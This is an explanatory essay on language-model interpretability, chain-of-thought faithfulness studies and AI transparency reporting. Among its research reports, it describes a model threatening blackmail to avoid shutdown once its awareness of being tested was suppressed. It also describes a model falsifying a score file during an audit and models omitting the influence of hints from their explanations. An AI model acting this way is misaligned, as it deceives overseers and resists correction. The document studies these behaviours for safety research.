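Researchers who use probing usually start from a category that linguists already use and test whether the model's states contain it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers more often start from something the model does and look for the components responsible. The two traditions still have a good deal in common. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a grammatical task, and their main technique generalises a causal method that Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020. They also cite the dispute over attention weights as a reason to test their own explanation.

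The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The right name's score is 3.56 higher on average, which makes that name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues made a version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had computed for the altered sentence. If the score difference fell sharply, the head was important. They then worked backwards through the model, using the same method to find which earlier heads influenced the important ones, and identified 26 heads in seven classes.

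The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, also at the second "John", attend to "went", where previous token heads have stored the information that the preceding word was "John". Both routes signal that the name has occurred before, and where.

At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) pick up this signal from the second "John". They pass it to three name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name movers raise the score of whichever name they attend to, which is now mainly "Mary". The signal depends more on the position of "John" than on the name itself.

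Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this prevents the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The last class is eight backup name movers, most of which take over only if the ordinary name movers fail.

These descriptions have better support than the description of the place-name head in the news summariser studied by Baan and colleagues, which was based on little more than a readable attention pattern. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended to a single name. In over 95 per cent of cases that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

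### Testing whether the circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" narrowly, to mean whether the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model. They switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with that head's average output over the sentences with three names. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the performance.

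A circuit can pass this test while leaving out much of the mechanism. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer, a researcher who finds only one of them will see it perform perfectly. GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backups took over.

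Their test of completeness is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and compare the results. If F is the average score difference, C the circuit, M the model and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should always be small. In the imagined model, removing the known sub-circuit leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model still works, so the gap is large. The real circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when a program searched for the worst sets, it found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score difference.

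Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. On its own it matched the model to within 0.1, but it did much worse than the full circuit when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst sets to remove, both circuits failed about equally badly. The 26 heads therefore describe the model's usual behaviour on these sentences well, but they don't reliably show what it would do with some heads disabled. This would matter to a developer who wanted to remove a behaviour by switching off the heads that produce it.

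The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model excludes whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name first from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, whereas an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

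The explanation covers attention heads but not the networks of computing units between them, although the model can't do the task when all of those networks after the first layer are switched off. It also concerns only the choice between two names, in sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent, so it often gave considerable weight to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at about 80 per cent, presumably because the paper counts an answer as correct only if the right name is more probable than every other word.

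The circuit has become a standard example, which makes it less useful as a test of new methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, which takes its list of heads from published work. The description attributes the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley, and it wrongly presents the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the score of "John". Despite such errors, an AI system that does interpretability research could get most of the heads right from memory, without analysing the model.

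### Sparse features and circuit tracing

An attention head is a coarse unit, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated features because of superposition. Researchers therefore train a second model to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of features. There may be millions of features, but only a few are active at a time. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features. People then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

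In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such features to build a replacement model. They kept the original model's attention and replaced its networks of computing units with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the state at one layer and helps to predict the networks' output at that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of a sample of prompts. The sample left out the easiest cases by including only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

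To explain a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back in and fix the attention weights at their original values. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. But they can now calculate one feature's direct effect on another by multiplying the first feature's activity by a weight, as in the film program. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows.

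In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each activates features for producing the word's first letter in the right place, and these lead to a feature for "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

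The researchers also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. By comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", they found that features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. According to Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the companion paper also showed that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

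Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers have to check it against the original model. They suppressed features in the original and measured how much later features changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each additional layer.

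How many cases the method can explain depends on what counts as an explanation. On one prompt, 61 per cent of the influence on the output ran entirely through features rather than unexplained errors, compared with 37 per cent when each layer had a separate transcoder. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of third-party notes on the research, only about 25 per cent of prompts gave satisfying insight. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention was not central to the computation.

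The graphs can be useless when attention is crucial to the answer. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph shows that a feature for the correct option led to "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention in terms of features and adding the results to the graphs. In another case, nobody could trace why the model refused a disguised request for malicious software, because almost everything at the disguised words was unexplained error.

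Making these graphs easier to read can also make them less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from layer-by-layer transcoders shows a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer version is easier to read because it merges the repeated steps, but it misrepresents the original model if the model contains this chain.

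### Words that a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the step of naming features by starting from the model's vocabulary. For each token, they look for the direction in the internal states that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either now or later in the text. They calculate

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at a given layer)

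over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This is a table of gradients, which shows how a small change at the given layer usually affects the last one. Multiplying a state by J and applying the model's own final step gives a ranking of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the ranking in its middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

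The lens's directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal states. To test whether this part has a special role, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. They split the model's representation of the item into the part inside the lens's directions and the rest. Swapping the first part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in only 5 per cent.

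Another experiment confirms the warning about probes. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks, so someone reading only that list could not have known that only the first task depended on the direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that suppressing the most active of these directions reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but left fluency intact.

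Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words often failed, which may mean that the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or that the lens represents them badly. They also compared the lens with the tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a map from each layer to the model's output. On questions with an intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer but not the step. Because the developers of the new method ran this comparison themselves, an independent one would be more convincing.

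### How transparent does this make a model?

Anthropic presents the lens as a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying. The swaps partly support this claim, since they show that some of the listed words stand for information the model later uses. Even a partial view can help a developer with a specific question. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never does. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, which the output alone did not reveal.

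But these methods leave most of a large model unexplained. By Lipton's criteria, they describe more of its parts but don't make the whole any easier to work through. They may also fail to explain a particular output, because that output may depend on attention, on unexplained errors or on a concept without a token of its own.

The names researchers give to the parts can also mislead. With a probe, the researcher chooses the categories in advance, and the model may divide language up differently. With heads and sparse features, people choose the names afterwards, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are typically much too coarse. The lens's labels come from the vocabulary, but people still have to interpret them. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file during a pre-release audit, the lens showed "realistic" at the sentence where it decided to do so. Anthropic thinks this probably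 means the model intended the data to look plausible. The word fits that reading, but it could also reflect a judgement about whether the task was genuine. Researchers would need a further intervention to tell which reading is right.

This work is also laborious. Wang and colleagues needed a whole paper for one construction in a small model. Training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, and even a simplified attribution graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Automatic labelling and better displays will reduce the effort, but a person still has to judge whether an interpretation of the graph is correct.

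Finally, nearly all of these methods require the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Anthropic also released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models. Outsiders can use these to check whether the methods work in general, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic keeps its parameters private. A hospital or bank that uses Claude therefore has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happens inside it.

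## Can a language model explain itself in words?

Reading a model's internal states requires access to its parameters and a specialist to interpret the results. Asking the model for its reasons requires neither, and anyone can read the reply, which is a free-text explanation. Finding out whether the explanation describes what produced the answer is much harder.

### Learning from people's explanations

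Some early systems learned to explain themselves by imitating people. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Paid annotators read each pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a reason for the label. For this pair, the annotator wrote that holding a stick means using one's hands.

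The researchers then trained a network to predict a label and write an explanation for it. Training minimised

α × (label error) + (1 − α) × (explanation error)

where α sets the balance and the explanation error is larger the less probable the network finds the annotator's words. The network labelled 83.96 per cent of new pairs correctly, almost the same as a network without explanations (84.01 per cent). In a sample of 100 pairs it got 80 labels right, but only about 35 per cent of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

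Like any training on reasons written by people, this training doesn't ensure that the explanations describe how the network chose its labels. Camburu and colleagues mention that words like "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, so a network can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. Suppose it labels "The cyclist is sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "sleeping". This kind of training rewards plausible explanations, so it would still reward the network for writing that people can't sleep while riding a bicycle, even though the network didn't use that fact to choose the label.

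Camburu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which one network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71 per cent in the better version, but 64 per cent of the explanations were now correct. They saw this as a reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, disagree. To write an explanation of the correct label, the first network must already have worked out the label, and people phrase explanations of contradictions differently from those of other labels, so the second network may only need to recognise the phrasing. A network that Camburu and colleagues trained to guess the label from the annotators' explanations was right 96.83 per cent of the time. A rationale generator has the same fault if it encodes its decision in the words it selects.

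Kumar and Talukdar's system writes one explanation for each label, and another network uses these explanations to choose a label. Researchers can then alter an explanation and see whether the choice changes. An explanation's phrasing could still reveal the label, so they added training examples in which the network has to prefer the right explanation to others of the same type taken from different sentence pairs. They admit that the network could still learn other shortcuts.

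### Reasoning before the answer

Large language models can write explanations without a special collection of examples. Given a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", they produce a chain of thought before answering, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

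Many researchers therefore treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

But a chain of thought explains an answer only if it influenced the answer and states what else influenced it. A model might follow its written argument exactly without mentioning that a remark by the user led it to produce that argument. Or it might correctly describe a calculation it had completed before writing anything. Researchers have tested these two conditions with different experiments.

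### Does the text influence the answer?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer by changing the reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2 per cent own at least four, and chose that option. The researchers then changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent in one sentence of the reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so the text had clearly influenced this answer.

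The researchers also cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. They ran both tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 175 billion parameters. In the table, a score of 0.44 means roughly that the answer differed from the original in 44 per cent of cases, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Text cut off | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
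|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| School science, harder | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| School science, easier | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

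The reasoning text affected the model's answers a good deal in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. The accuracy figures explain part of this difference. If a model gets 96 per cent of questions right both with and without reasoning, its two answers can differ on at most 8 per cent of questions. A low score here shows that the model didn't need the text, but the text may still correctly describe how the model found the answer. Lanham and colleagues similarly say that reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer may still be faithful.

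The same caution applies to their finding on model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, and they concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* checks whether this holds beyond the single family of proprietary models they used. As its title suggests, a more capable model may change its answer less often because it more often knows the answer already.

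Lanham and colleagues also ran two tests for hidden uses of the text. The extra tokens might help only by giving the model more computation, so the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than with no reasoning. The model might also have encoded information in its choice of words, so they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed almost the same. These results make both kinds of unfaithfulness less likely for this model. But as the researchers say, they had no independent way to observe its real reasoning, and there may be other kinds of unfaithfulness that they didn't test.

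### Does the text mention what influenced the answer?

To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence, so that they know what the text ought to mention. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, as Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought offered other reasons and didn't mention the examples. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that this refutes the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

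*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example of how such a test is scored. The researchers ask a model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answers (A) Mississippian. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model switches to (B) Hohokam. In one response, it writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but "I should respect the professor's choice". In another, it simply claims that the Hohokam built temple mounds. A second language model judges whether each response mentions that the cue changed the answer, so the first response passes and the second fails.

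Only switched answers count towards the score. If a model switches to the suggested answer on 40 of 200 questions and acknowledges the cue in 10 of those 40, it scores 25 per cent. A few switches may be unrelated to the cue, because models changed their answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time anyway. The cues that Chua and Evans used typically produced switches in 10 to 30 per cent of cases.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor in 59 per cent of switched answers, compared with 7 per cent for a model built on the same base without this training. Chua and Evans suspect that the usual training of chat models is partly to blame. Developers often score the whole response with a reward model, which imitates human preferences. The score can't reflect whether the cue changed the answer, and it may be higher for a confident argument than for an admission of doubt. DeepSeek-R1's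 training instead mainly rewarded correct final answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, its scores strongly favoured those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers used. If Chua and Evans are right, preference training has the same fault as training on e-SNLI, because it rewards explanations that people like.

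Reasoning models still often fail to mention what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so even a detailed explanation may be incomplete.

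Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases. This rate depended little on the number of parameters and more on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged using an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79.4 per cent of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5 per cent.

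These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 are an example:

| Study | Hint | How the researchers judged the text | Acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Language model | 59 |
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside an option | Language model | 25 |
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | Language model | 39 |
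| Young | Six kinds, worded more explicitly | Language model | 74.8 |
| Young | The same responses | Key phrases, then three language models | 94.8 |

The last two rows differ by 20 points although the responses are the same. Matching key phrases counts any mention of the professor, while the stricter judge counts a mention only if the answer depended on the professor. Nobody had labelled the responses by hand, so we can't tell which figure is more accurate. A percentage for a model's honesty about its reasons therefore means little unless we know which hints and judge were used.

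Young also searched for such phrases separately in the reasoning and in the final answer, which may be all that a user reads. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information. They may just be keeping the final answer short, but either way, a user who reads only that answer doesn't learn about the hint.

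### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make a text unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that happens in a transformer, so it may be accurate but incomplete. They ran the hint test on three small models and found that, when a model switched its answer, its text failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then examined these failures in other ways.

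First they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one setting 60 per cent, so those texts had influenced the answer despite omitting the hint. They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)

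indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, original text)

where the new text is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new text, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the new text. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

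This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning disclosed everything that influenced the answer. Text that argues for Hohokam will make a model more likely to answer Hohokam. The professor's remark then affects the answer through an argument that never mentions the professor, and a reader has no way of knowing that it did.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times, to see whether they would eventually mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that single texts are incomplete. Yet a model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its texts would also reach 90 per cent in 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.9. They respond to such doubts by arguing that chance alone should produce similar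 growth for every hint, whereas other hints showed almost no increase. But if a model mentions a hint once in 1,000 texts, the chance of a mention in 16 attempts is still only 1.6 per cent, which would look like almost no increase. Besides, a user normally sees only one response.

The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. An incomplete explanation may be enough for someone who wants to check a calculation. But a doctor who has mentioned a tentative diagnosis needs to know whether the model reached the same diagnosis independently, so leaving out the doctor's remark is a serious failure. The hint test measures this kind of disclosure well, but it doesn't measure the faithfulness of the whole explanation.

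### When the model can't do without the text

A model can be influenced by a professor's opinion without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines what happens when the influence is too complicated for that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002.

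When the models had to write out their reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always showed that they had used it. In 21,272 such responses, METR found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This supports the pattern Lanham and colleagues found with algebra problems, where the model needed its reasoning and the text had the most influence on its answer.

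However, METR's standard is more lenient than the hint studies'. If the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that shows the calculation passes even if it claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2. When METR required models to admit to using the clue, they did not do so reliably, even for complicated clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

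A model's reasoning can still be useful to a suspicious reader when it isn't candid. METR had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the prompt, and decide whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8 per cent of the others. At these rates, if only one response in 100 used a clue, about four in five alarms would be false. Later models may also be harder to read. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less informative for oversight than that of its predecessor.

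### Asking "why did you say that?"

When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the reply is a post-hoc explanation, but most of the experiments above tested reasoning written before the answer. The closest evidence comes from two other tests by Chua and Evans. In one, they inserted into the conversation an answer that the model would not normally give, presented it as the model's own, and asked the model to reconsider. When the inserted answer influenced the final one, the three reasoning models mentioned this in only 0 to 10 per cent of cases. In the other test, the user replied to a model's answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Models that changed their answer almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

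A user therefore can't conclude much from what the reply leaves out. Suppose a user has mentioned an opinion and thinks there is an even chance that it swayed the model. If the model reports such an influence 25 per cent of the time when it exists, and never when it doesn't, a reply that doesn't mention the opinion lowers the chance only from 50 to 43 per cent. If the model reported it 90 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to 9 per cent, but users rarely know how often their model reports such influences. A reported influence is stronger evidence, though a model may also mention a remark that made no difference.

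A model's explanation can still be useful as an argument. If it includes the calculation that 24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent, the user can check the arithmetic, which is correct whether or not the model calculated it that way. The user can also check a quoted law or a reported symptom without trusting the model's account of how it reached its answer.

It is better to test whether a particular remark influenced a model's answer than to ask the model. The user can ask the same question in a new conversation without the remark and compare the answers. Because answers also vary by chance, this takes several attempts with the remark and several without it.

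## What do developers disclose about data and models?

Users can test whether a remark changed a chatbot's answer, but they can't find out what text the model learned from or which tests its developer ran before release unless the developer publishes this information. Researchers have designed standard documents for these disclosures and measured how much developers leave out.

### Forms of documentation

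Computational linguists designed the data statement, a description of a collection of text or speech. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every collection should come with one, so that its users know whose language it contains. In it, the compilers explain why they chose the texts and name the variety of the language, since "English" could mean the English of Lagos or of Ohio. They describe the speakers or writers by age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class, and do the same for the annotators who labelled the texts. They also state when and where people produced the language, whether they spoke or wrote, and for whom.

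Suppose a clinic in Glasgow is considering a program that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones. The supplier reports an accuracy of 94 per cent. The clinic compares the data statement for the training messages with what it knows about its own patients:

| | Training messages | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Language variety | American English | Scottish English and Scots |
| Writers over 65 | 5 per cent | 60 per cent |
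| Situation | Posts to a public health forum | Private messages to a nurse |
| People who judge urgency | Nursing students in Ohio | Nurses in Glasgow |

A patient who writes "been boaking since Tuesday" has been retching for days, but a program that wasn't trained on the word may treat the message as routine. The clinic can't tell this from the accuracy figure, because the supplier tested the program on messages from the same forum. The clinic can find the mismatch in the data statement before using the program on anyone. It would still need to test the program on local messages to estimate how many it will get wrong.

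Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that describe the characteristics of electronic components. A datasheet can describe any kind of data, including images. It gives less detail about language and speakers than a data statement does, but more about the history of the dataset. The dataset's compilers answer questions about who paid for the data, how they collected and cleaned it, whether the people in it consented, what others should not use it for, and who will correct errors.

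Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. In a model card, the developer states a trained model's intended uses, training and test data, test results and known limits. Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to report results separately for different groups of people, which would help the clinic a great deal. The program's 94 per cent accuracy could combine 96 per cent for younger writers with 56 per cent for the 5 per cent of writers over 65 (0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 56 = 94). Among the clinic's patients, 60 per cent of whom are over 65, the same program would then be right only 72 per cent of the time (0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 56 = 72).

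Authors complete the Responsible NLP checklist when they submit a research paper to ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences in computational linguistics. They state whether the paper discusses its limitations and risks, the licences of its data, any personal information in the data, the languages and groups of people covered, the computing time, and the recruitment and pay of annotators. For each question, they point to the relevant section or explain why there is none. A "yes" means only that the paper addresses the point somewhere. The checklist does not apply when companies describe their models in their own documents, without peer review.

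### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that many companies publish a model card or technical report without essential facts about the model. Six of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and OpenAI, failed all four tests for disclosing these facts, one of which covers the model's size, architecture, and types of input and output. Companies may also publish these documents late. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google took so long to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

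The Index is the most detailed survey of what companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which they and others build products. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which its disclosure meets a written standard. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4 per cent. They settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies respond, and these responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

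| Company | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

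Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit their average of 40.69. Without the top three companies, the average would be 30.

The companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points on average. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use the model, 26 per cent for computing power, 29 per cent for the model's impact and 31 per cent for how they acquired the training data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. They averaged 69 per cent for rules on acceptable use and 75 per cent for safeguards that the companies provide or recommend to those who build on the model.

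Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their model's capabilities, which help to sell the model. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions on an exam were in the training data, and the model answers all 30 correctly and 60 per cent of the rest. It scores 72, but would score only about 60 on an exam with only new questions.

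Readers should treat the total scores with some caution because every indicator counts equally. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns one point, the same as disclosing overlap with test questions. A company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can even earn a point by saying so and naming the firm that does know.

### Has transparency declined?

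The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers presented the latest result as a decline in transparency, but the companies, the indicators and the method of reporting had also changed.

The 2025 edition added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025. Score changes reported by Wan and colleagues and in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) imply that these nine averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by five or six points rather than 17. Some individual scores changed much more, with Mistral losing 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

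Even this smaller fall may be partly due to indicators that were harder to meet. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote the other 55. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other indicators became easier to meet, such as one that required companies to disclose only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

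Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2023 the researchers collected public information. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 therefore came from asking companies for information. In 2025 only seven of the 23 companies contacted agreed to write a report. Those seven averaged 54, while the six companies whose reports the Index team prepared averaged 25.

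Part of this gap exists because companies that agree to write a report are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this using six indicators for which the evidence is always public, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others earned 3.5. This difference is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so writing the report probably raises a company's score considerably. But refusing to write one is also a choice not to disclose.

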